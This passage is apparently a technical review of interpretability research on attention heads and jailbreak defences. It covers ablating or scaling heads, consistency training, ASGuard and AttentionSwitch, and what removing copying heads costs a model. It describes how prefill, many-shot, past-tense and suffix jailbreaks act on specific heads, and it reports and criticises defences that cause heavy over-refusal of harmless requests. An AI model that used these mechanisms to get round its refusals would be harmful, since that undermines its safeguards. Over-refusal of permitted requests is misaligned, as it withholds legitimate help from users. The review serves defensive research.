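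A more specific test would cut attention to the opening only in heads that score highly for induction or retrieval, then only in function vector heads, and then only in random heads from the same layers. Each cut would have to remove the same amount of attention. If cutting the induction and retrieval heads alone produced most of the fall in harmful content, copying would be a strong candidate for the mechanism. Running the same test on harmless answers with supplied openings would show whether the jailbreak depends on these heads more than ordinary writing does.

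### The search for a refusal circuit

Kwon also looked for a small set of heads responsible for refusal. He zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, while the model responded to plain harmful requests. The refusal rate didn't drop for any of them, and it stayed at 100% when he removed all the heads in a middle layer. The ablations did change the model's next-token logits, so faulty code didn't cause the result.

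Removing larger groups of heads, either those in the first layer or those in every layer, lowered the refusal rate to zero. But when Kwon read the answers, they were gibberish, which the keyword test had counted as non-refusals. With all attention removed, the model gave the same meaningless string whatever the user asked.

Removing the attention heads one layer at a time had a similar result in Phi-3-medium. Only removing the first layer's heads made much difference. This reduced refusals from 100% to 69% on a set of 16 requests, but it also made the model's writing less coherent. Kwon concludes that refusal has no compact circuit of attention heads in these models, though he didn't test individual MLP neurons or features.

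This seems to conflict with the safety heads that Deng and colleagues found, but the two experiments tested models in different conditions. Kwon's model was refusing every request, so removing one head could have weakened its tendency to refuse without changing any answer. Deng and colleagues removed heads during a jailbreak, when many requests may have been close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying, so a small loss could change the outcome. Kwon also removed heads only one at a time or by whole layers, and would have missed a small group of heads that can compensate for one another.

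The ablation method also matters. Kwon's zeroing resembles shrinking head outputs, which barely affected refusal in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but flattening attention had a large effect. Repeating Kwon's search with flattened attention during a weak prefill jailbreak, one that the model resists about half the time, would be a much more sensitive test.

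## Removing or rescaling attention heads as a defence

Researchers have tried to stop jailbreaks by removing attention heads, retraining where heads attend, and learning how much to scale each head's output. None of the studies below selected heads by how well they copy, so their evidence about copying heads is indirect.

### A narrow fault and its repair

One fault in how models attend to text was easy to repair, though exploiting it isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. When a user asks a model to repeat a single word many times, the model may eventually drift into unrelated text, which in ChatGPT included memorised training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the fault to the way models treat the first token.

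A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. Models commonly use the first token for this, and researchers call it an attention sink. In Llama-2, the sink forms in two steps:

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive mark in its residual stream.
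2. One or two neurons (single units inside an MLP) in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values at that position. Heads in later layers then attend to it strongly.

A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark. In simplified form, suppose $k$ other tokens come first, followed by $n$ copies of one token, and a first-layer head attends to all of them equally. At the last copy, its output is

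$$\text{output} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,v + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar v_{\text{prefix}}$$

where $v$ is the repeated token's value vector and $\bar v_{\text{prefix}}$ is the average value of the tokens before the run. With 10 earlier tokens and 1,000 copies, the earlier tokens contribute about 1%. The output is then almost exactly $v$, which is what the head would produce if the token stood alone at the start of a text. The neurons respond as they would to a first token, and the repeated words become false sinks. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1, 1,000 in Llama-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

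The repair for Llama-2 changes one neuron and no attention heads. It records the neuron's activity at the second token, where no sink should form, and uses that value at every later position, leaving the first token's sink in place. Across five standard tests, Llama-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Similar repairs lowered Mistral-7B's scores by between 0.48 and 1.11 points on every test, and Llama-1's largest loss was 1.83 points. Yona and colleagues demonstrate the repair with example outputs but don't give a success rate, and they caution that it doesn't remove transformers' underlying weakness to repeated tokens.

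The circuit Yona and colleagues found doesn't include induction heads, although the fault involves repetition. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the first-layer heads that leave the mark can't be induction heads. The model also fails here by ceasing to copy, and induction heads would be a more likely cause of the opposite failure, where a model gets stuck repeating a phrase. Yona and colleagues did not test induction heads directly, so some in later layers may still react to the false sinks.

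The repair fixes the neuron's value after the first token of a text. The neuron normally does little there, so the repair changes almost nothing until the fault occurs. Copying heads are active throughout ordinary text, so a developer can't expect fixing their values to have so little effect.

### Removing heads that suppress refusal

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) ablated attention heads in reasoning models. They first trained a classifier to estimate from the last layer's residual stream whether a model was going to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the classifier's refusal score rose during the chain of thought and levelled off, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

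Those last tokens are a fixed marker that ends the chain of thought, and they are the same for harmful and harmless requests. The drop occurred only on harmful requests, so something in the earlier text must cause it. Only attention heads can carry information from that text to the marker.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers took each head's contribution to the residual stream at the drop, $\Delta h$, and gave it to the classifier alone:

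$$s = W^\top \Delta h + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's learned weights and offset. A low score means the head pushes the model away from refusal. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, did this strongly, and Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

Ablating the top 3% of these heads, or about 31 in a model with 1,024, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Two of the models studied, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, originally gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests on JailbreakBench. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, the rates were 19% and 38%.

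Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. This is weaker evidence than the drop in harmful answers, because the researchers used the same classifier to choose the heads and to measure the result. Removing heads that lower a score will usually raise that score, whether or not the model behaves differently.

Yin and colleagues did not use the 10% ablation to generate answers, because removing so many heads can make the output collapse. The 3% ablation may also have made answers less harmful by making them less coherent, even though they rescaled the remaining output to keep its size stable. The reasoning scores in their main results come from models they fine-tuned, not the ablated ones, so those scores don't show how much ability the models lost through ablation.

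The researchers themselves preferred another approach. They point out that one head's output can serve several tasks at once, that other components may compensate for a missing head, and that existing software doesn't readily support such changes. They therefore used the drop in the refusal score to choose training examples. If $I$ is the highest score during the chain of thought and $I'$ is the score at the end, the size of the drop is

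$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

An example whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a drop of 0.7, and one whose score stays at 0.9 has a drop of zero. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, respectively.

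Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples reduced attack success further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points. The main comparison doesn't include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed.

The suppression heads carry information forward from the chain of thought, as a retrieval head might. But the researchers chose them only by their effect on the refusal score, so it isn't known whether any of them copy text.

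### Why partial scaling may fail

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* compared complete ablation with gentler changes to the same kind of heads. To find candidates, the researchers measured how much each head's output changed under a jailbreak. The simplest of the three measures they tried, the change in the length of the output vector, worked best. They then ablated the candidates on one set of prompts, kept the heads whose removal reduced compliance most, and tested these on a separate set. Without ablation, the model complied with 74% of the jailbreaks in the second set.

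Ablating the attention heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and had little effect on responses to harmless instructions. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or adding a bias to their attention scores, didn't work reliably.

Refusal may involve a threshold, which could explain why removing a head works better than scaling it down. Suppose an agreeable opening leads a refusal by 4 logits, and one head contributes 6 logits in the opening's favour. Halving the head's output leaves the opening ahead by 1, so the most likely response doesn't change. Removing the head puts the refusal ahead by 2. The search may also have favoured ablation, because the researchers chose the heads by the effect of removing them completely.

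The paper describes ablation as a coarse edit. Its check on harmless instructions is useful evidence that ablation doesn't cause general over-refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model can still quote a document or learn from examples. The researchers did not select the heads for their copying behaviour, and a head whose output changes under a jailbreak could have almost any function.

### Training attention to stay the same

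The same study also tried training the model to keep its attention stable. Each training pair contains a plain prompt and a version with misleading text wrapped around it. For every head and every token that the two prompts share, the method compares where the head attends in each case. The loss is the average of the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all heads, shared tokens and layers:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

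$P$ is the head's attention on the plain prompt and $Q$ is its attention on the wrapped one. The divergence is zero if they match. If a head normally puts 80% of its attention on the dangerous part of a request, but only 30% when the request is wrapped in a story, training pushes the 30% back towards 80%.

The table shows attack success before and after this training on three sets of harmful requests, with 100 requests from each.

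| Model | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |

The training helped the Gemma models most and made Qwen3-4B much less safe. Qwen3-4B had refused almost everything to begin with, so it had little room to improve. It also had less training data, because the researchers kept only requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. That left 65 of 400 requests for Qwen3-4B and between 137 and 175 for the others. The loss rewards stable attention and has no term for refusing, so it does not directly prevent a model from becoming more compliant.

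General ability barely changed. Llama's average over three tests of mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy fell from 43.6% to 42.3%, and the averages for both Gemma models stayed the same.

The method can do little against a prefill jailbreak, because the supplied opening doesn't change attention within the prompt. Training reduced the extra compliance caused by a prefill from 52% to 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and left it at 36% in Gemma-3-27B. Training both models on their outputs instead, so that they respond to the attack as they would to the plain request, reduced the extra compliance to zero.

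The study's closest test to a many-shot jailbreak measured whether a model would take on an identity from biographical facts in its context. Given 32 facts about a villain or dictator, each harmless by itself, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted that person's identity 93% of the time. Training to stabilise attention reduced this to 49%, and training on outputs reduced it to zero.

The method trains every head, so it doesn't identify which ones matter. It presumably affects copying heads along with the rest, but its reference is the model's own attention on plain prompts, which might preserve ordinary copying better than ablation does. The tests of general ability don't measure this.

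### ASGuard's learned scaling

*ASGuard* chooses heads for one attack, the past-tense jailbreak, and then learns how to change them. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and reworded each 20 times. They separated requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense from those it refused in both tenses.

For each group, they traced a circuit by estimating how much every connection between two components contributed to the difference between the two versions. If $z_u$ is component $u$'s output on the past-tense prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the present-tense one, the score of its connection to component $v$ is

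$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}\right|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

The first factor measures how much the output changed. The second estimates how much changing that output affects the loss $L$, averaged over $m = 100$ steps between the two prompts. This approximates patching every connection separately, which would take far longer. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and then looked for heads that appeared only in the circuits of successful attacks. They found 11 such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B.

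Because ablating these heads left most of the attack intact, the researchers instead kept them and multiplied each channel of their outputs by a learned number:

$$H' = H \odot s$$

$H$ is the head's output, $s$ is a vector of the same length, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The researchers train only $s$ to make the model refuse the reworded requests. In the final step, they fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place and then remove the scaling. They hope that the model will learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

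The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Method | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Ablating the 11 heads | 29% | 34.7% | 65.2 |
| Scaling the 11 heads | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Scaling 10 random heads | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Full ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
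| Full ASGuard with 10 random heads | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |

Full ASGuard cut attack success by 34 points and preserved the model's knowledge, but it made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless requests. Over-refusal rose from 12.9% to 70.5% in Qwen2.5, from 43.5% to 69.2% in OLMo-2 and from 70.5% to 88.0% in Gemma-2. The paper presents the result as a good balance between safety and usefulness, but over-refusal counts for only a sixth of the score it uses to compare methods. A developer of a general assistant would probably give over-refusal more weight.

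The results for random heads weaken the case that the choice of heads explains the defence's effect. Scaling the chosen heads reduced attack success by 29 points. Scaling random heads reduced it by 17 points, with a much smaller rise in over-refusal and a smaller drop in MMLU score. With the fine-tuning step added, scaling random heads reduced attack success more than scaling the chosen heads did, but over-refusal reached 89.0%.

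This is less surprising because scaling can shrink, enlarge or reverse parts of a head's output, and training adjusts it in whatever way makes refusal more likely. In Llama, the scaling vectors for 11 heads contain 1,408 adjustable numbers. A modest set of random heads also has enough of these numbers for training to produce refusals. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods to the same level of over-refusal and then measure attack success.

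Scaling alone can also damage a model badly. In Gemma-2, it reduced the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3, while full ASGuard left it unchanged. As with Head Competition Steering, further training seems to remove much of the damage from intervening directly on heads.

The ASGuard heads aren't known to retrieve or repeat text either, though some of them carry information about tense. ASGuard tested whether a classifier could tell the tense of a prompt from each head's output. With the two best heads in Llama, the classifier was right 73% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

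### Different attacks involve different heads

The researchers repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for two other jailbreaks. They found four heads for optimised suffixes and two for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. The past-tense and suffix lists shared only one head, head 3 in the first layer, and the LogiBreak list shared none with either.

The three lists share only one head, which can't be an induction head because it is in the first layer. If every jailbreak worked by activating the same copying heads, those heads should have appeared in all three lists. This is evidence against a single circuit behind all jailbreaks, and it fits the view that rewording a request works differently from giving the model examples to imitate.

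This is only moderate evidence, because the search by design excludes many heads that appear in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks, even if they are essential to the successful ones. General copying heads could easily be among them. When the researchers ran Zhou and colleagues' search for safety heads on the same model, it often picked heads that were active in both successful and failed attacks, but rarely those specific to the past tense.

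The lists are also so short that even one shared head is more than would be expected by chance. If lists of 11 and 4 heads were drawn at random from 1,024, the expected overlap would be 0.04 heads, and the chance of any overlap would be about 4%. A looser threshold might reveal more shared heads. And the lists don't cover many-shot or prefill jailbreaks, which are the most likely to involve copying.

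Defences transferred between attacks better than the head lists would suggest. Training Llama with ASGuard against the past-tense attack also reduced the success rates of the other two, from 15% to 1% for optimised suffixes and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak. The training may have repaired something outside the listed heads that the attacks share. But the trained model also refuses two-thirds of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it may resist the other attacks simply because it is more cautious.

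### Redirecting heads without removing them

A few methods leave the heads in place and change what they read or write. DeTAM, by Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), finds heads that are sensitive to jailbreaks and changes where they attend as the model runs. Arai and colleagues (2025) find heads that help cause harmful answers and shift their outputs towards those that accompany refusal. CAST, by Cai and colleagues (2026), finds heads where safety training would interfere with general language ability and restricts the training to other heads.

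These descriptions come from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), in which Obidov, Yu and colleagues object that all such methods choose which heads to change before deciding how to change them. The best heads to change may depend on the type of change. For example, amplifying a head might help even if removing it does not. All three methods select heads by their role in jailbreaks or safety training, so none establishes that its heads copy.

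### Scaling that depends on the prompt

AttentionSwitch learns which heads to change and how much to change them at the same time. It leaves the model's own parameters alone and multiplies each selected head's output by a single positive number:

$$\hat o = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $o$ and $\tilde q$ are the head's output and query at one position, with the query rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the length of the query. Each head has its own learned vector $w$ and number $b$, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ controls how strong the changes can be. If the expression in square brackets is zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and the head's output is unchanged. A value of −0.7 roughly halves the output, and 0.7 roughly doubles it.

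AttentionSwitch's $\alpha$ depends on the query, so the same head can work normally on one prompt and be much weaker on another, whereas ASGuard applies the same scaling to every prompt. AttentionSwitch also keeps the proportions between the channels of a head's output, which ASGuard can change.

The method selects heads by learning a score for each one. During training, it adds random noise to the scores to try different combinations of heads, and scales only the heads with the highest noisy scores. It learns the scores and the scaling together. By default, it ultimately selects 20% of the heads, or about 205 in Llama-3.1-8B. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals typical of the model, and harmless requests with the model's usual answers.

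Obidov and colleagues used only 30 training examples, half of them harmful, and tested the method on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, six of which were absent from training. The table compares the results with those for the undefended model and ASGuard.

| Model | Attacks rejected: none | AttentionSwitch | ASGuard | Over-refusal: none | AttentionSwitch | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
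| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 99.6% | 90.0% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7% | 92.1% | 62.1% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2% | 91.6% | 75.1% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8% | 99.8% | 78.4% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Most of the models rejected far more attacks with AttentionSwitch than with ASGuard. Over-refusal hardly changed in four of the five models, but Llama went from refusing 19 of the 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous (7.6%) to refusing 33 (13.2%). With 120 training examples, it refused 14.0%. Llama's MMLU score didn't fall, and it still answered 98.0% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 99.4% before.

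The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASGuard, which was designed to repair one known attack using much more data. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly with so little data. Models trained on the same 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks on average but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence, a harder test than the fixed prompts used here.

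### Choosing when to intervene

Further experiments separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of how AttentionSwitch scales them. Averaged over the five models, AttentionSwitch raised the rejection rate from 71.2% with no defence to 96.6%. Applying the same kind of scaling to every head raised it to 92.3%, and applying it to the 20% of heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure raised it to 94.7%. Selecting heads therefore helps, but scaling every head achieves about five-sixths of the gain.

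Making the scaling depend on the prompt mattered more. When Obidov and colleagues instead learned a fixed factor for each selected head, the average rejection rate fell to 82.9%. OpenChat's rate fell the most, from 91.6% to 56.3%, while Llama's fell only from 99.6% to 98.1%. The success of AttentionSwitch doesn't contradict the earlier finding that partial scaling works poorly, because the consistency-training study multiplied a few heads by the same factor on every prompt, while AttentionSwitch adjusts many heads by learned amounts that vary with the text.

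The number of heads also mattered. With only 1% of them scaled, 81.7% of attacks were rejected, averaged over three training-set sizes, compared with 98.1% when 20% were scaled. Rejection was highest at about 20 to 30% and generally declined beyond that. The defence needed a fifth of the heads to work well, which suggests that resistance to these attacks doesn't depend on a handful of components. It could also mean that small adjustments spread over many heads are easier to learn.

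Scaling copying heads according to the prompt is more promising than removing them. A developer could in principle weaken a head during a jailbreak and leave it at full strength when a user asks for a quotation. This would defend against the jailbreak without impairing legitimate copying, provided the method can tell the two situations apart. A many-shot jailbreak and a long set of legitimate examples may affect a copying head in similar ways, since both give the model a pattern to follow.

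AttentionSwitch hasn't been tested on that problem yet. None of its nine attack types is a many-shot or prefill jailbreak, and six optimise a string of tokens in different ways. It's also not known whether the heads it selects are copying heads. A selection this large would include some by chance. If Llama had 50 copying heads, a random selection of 205 heads would include about 10 of them.

A researcher could score every head on repeated random tokens and needle tests, train AttentionSwitch on many-shot jailbreaks, and compare the learned factors $\alpha$ for copying heads on jailbreaks and on equally long sets of harmless examples. If the method consistently weakened copying heads only on the jailbreaks, that would be evidence that a defender can reduce harmful imitation without removing the ability to copy. If it left the factors for copying heads near 1 and changed those for other heads,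 copying heads would be a poor target for this defence.

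## What a model loses when its copying heads are removed

Researchers have removed copying heads from several models to find out what those heads do, and a defender can use the same experiments to estimate what a model would lose without them. The losses are large on tasks that depend on the prompt, but they are easy to miss because other components can partly make up for a missing head and many popular benchmarks require little copying.

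### Learning from examples

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on repeated random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama) or 3% of heads with their averages over ordinary English text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

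In the main tests, the model had to learn an arbitrary rule from labelled examples. In one task, "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" because its letters repeat, while a random sequence such as "Z E W F" was labelled "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". A harder version had four kinds of word pair and four labels. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the four-label task.

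| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
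| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Removing about ten heads lowered Llama's score on repeated letters by 31.6 points, and removing 3% of its heads left it close to guessing. On the easier word-pair task, the smaller ablation lowered its score by only 3.2 points, but the larger one lowered it by 30. A defender who tested only the smaller ablation on word pairs would have thought it did almost no harm.

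In another test, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads and blocked only their induction pattern. With the pattern blocked in 1% of heads, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3% in Llama and 72.1% in InternLM2, close to the results of removing the heads entirely. Most of the loss therefore comes from losing the information these heads take from the examples, although some of them may be acting as function vector heads when they take it.

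The researchers measured how much more accurate models were on ordinary language tasks with ten examples than with none. Removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores eliminated much of this benefit on most tasks. When the model had to say whether a sentence was subjective, the benefit fell by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed. On a sentiment task it fell by 113%, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

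*From Copying to Composition* (2026) gives little evidence that a model which can't copy its examples will generalise from them instead. Silencing the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model lowered its accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt from 0.66 to 0.26 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. On combinations the prompt had not shown, accuracy rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. A model trained from the start to copy less, like the HAPAX model, may do better than one whose copying heads are removed after training.

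### Finding facts in a long text

In 2024, Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in increasing numbers, starting with the strongest. At first the models left out details. Asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model might mention the sandwich in the needle but omit the park. As the number of masked heads grew, the models made up answers more often. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test.

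Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, in which Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles that it could not have memorised. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% to 23.1%. Masking random heads had no significant effect. Users may not notice these failures, because the made-up answers are fluent.

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, ran a similar test on newer models. The models had to reproduce exactly a random five-character passphrase placed in a text of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Zeroing 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, and zeroing 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it from 100% to 58%. In both models, zeroing the same number of random heads did not affect accuracy.

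The ablation may have left some of Qwen's retrieval heads in place, so the remaining 58% doesn't show that the model can do without them. Bayram also identified retrieval heads with a stricter score, and the two lists had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.22 in Qwen, compared with 0.47 in OLMo.

Ablating only some of a model's retrieval heads can be misleading. Most current models encode position by rotating parts of each query and key at different speeds, and the slowest parts help heads distinguish distant positions. Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating eighth of the dimensions in some or all of a model's retrieval heads, and compared the result with zeroing the fastest eighth. In Mistral-7B, the difference in accuracy between the two was 0.5 points with 31% of retrieval heads changed, 22.5 points with 62% and 69 points with all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 4.5 points at 30%, 58.5 at 50%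 and 97.5 at 100%. A researcher who changed only a third of the heads would have seen little difference in either model.

### How other components hide the loss

One reason for such results is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small. When the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help copy "Mary" to the output. The logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

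Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation for a single head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 and its ablation removes all of that, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model has replaced 60% of the loss.

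In experiments on several model families, self-repair occurred for many later-layer heads, on ordinary text as well as special tasks. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

Self-repair doesn't always require spare copying heads. Some of it comes from the rescaling that a model applies to the residual stream before computing logits. Removing a head often makes the stream slightly shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the lengths before and after ablation, and no later component reacts, then

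$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Enlarging the rest of the stream by 2% offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in direct effects.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 task to two other heads, which normally lower the score of a token the model is about to copy. When the copying heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, so the correct name's score falls less than expected.

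Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there, and not a reserve that wakes up. They gradually changed the signal from one or two important neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the models judged statements true or false. They then measured how much other components supported the correct verdict:

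$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, component $r$ opposes the verdict by 1.0 in the normal model but supports it by 0.5 without the signal. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the missing signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

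This is good evidence for the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues studied only one token of output, so the result may not describe how a model compensates during a long answer. If the rule does hold for copying heads, turning a head down by half would trigger half as much compensation as removing it, so compensation would offset the same proportion of the effect in both cases.

Self-repair can make an ablation look both harmless and useless. Suppose a defender removes ten copying heads and other components take over most of their work. The model still quotes documents correctly, so the ablation seems harmless. The jailbreak also still works, so the heads seem irrelevant to it. Both conclusions may be wrong. If the defender keeps removing heads until the jailbreak fails, they also remove the backups, and ordinary copying may suddenly collapse.

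Finding the backups in advance is difficult. Gong and colleagues look for heads whose ablation matters more once the first group has been removed. Their method scored 0.94 at separating the known backups in GPT-2 small from other heads, where 0.5 is chance. Across a wider set of tests that included induction heads, though, its ranking correlated only weakly with measured compensation, at 0.12 on average.

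Disrupting copying without removing individual heads also damages the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports an experiment that deleted just two directions from the residual stream, chosen because many heads use them and because they carry information about position. This destroyed between 82% and 96% of copying in six models, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by at least 1.3 nats, which means the models gave the correct next token, on average, about a quarter of its former probability or less. Deleting random directions did little harm.

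### Benchmarks that need little copying

A short multiple-choice test such as MMLU mainly measures what a model already knows. When Wu and colleagues had Mistral answer MMLU questions and math word problems directly, masking retrieval heads made almost no difference. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, masking hurt performance considerably because the model lost track of information in the question, a problem that checking only direct answers would have missed.

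Removing copying heads may affect reasoning models differently. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found heads that follow the chain of thought step by step as the model writes its answer. The ten strongest of these heads overlapped very little with the ten strongest induction heads or retrieval heads. A reasoning model without its copying heads might therefore still follow its own chain of thought, but misread the question it is reasoning about.

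The damage can also be hard to see in general measures of language modelling. When Bayram zeroed the slowest dimensions in 30 of OLMo's retrieval heads, accuracy on the passphrase test fell by 11.5%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change cut passphrase accuracy by about 69 points and raised perplexity by 10%.

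The harm also depends on the length of the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating induction heads harmed next-token prediction more for tokens later in the text, while the harm from ablating function vector heads largely levelled off. Tests with short prompts therefore understate the harm that removing copying heads does in longer texts.

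### Tests that would show the damage

A developer considering this defence should run tests that the model can pass only by using its context, before and after the ablation. Removing random heads from the same layers would provide the control. Five tests would cover most of the likely damage:

- **Repeated random sequences.** The model has to continue a block of random tokens that it has already seen once.
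- **A fact in a long document.** The developer hides a random passphrase at different depths and asks for it. Harder versions should require the model to cite or rank passages, because simple recall can stay near 100% while those skills suffer.
- **Examples with arbitrary labels.** Labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" stop the model from guessing the task from the meaning of the labels. When Crosbie and Shutova used them on ordinary language tasks, removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy by about 20%.
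- **Identifiers in code.** A program defines an unusual variable name early on, and the model has to use it hundreds of lines later. Running the finished program would catch a name that is almost right.
- **Tool results.** A tool returns a random order number or file path, and the model has to pass it unchanged to the next tool.

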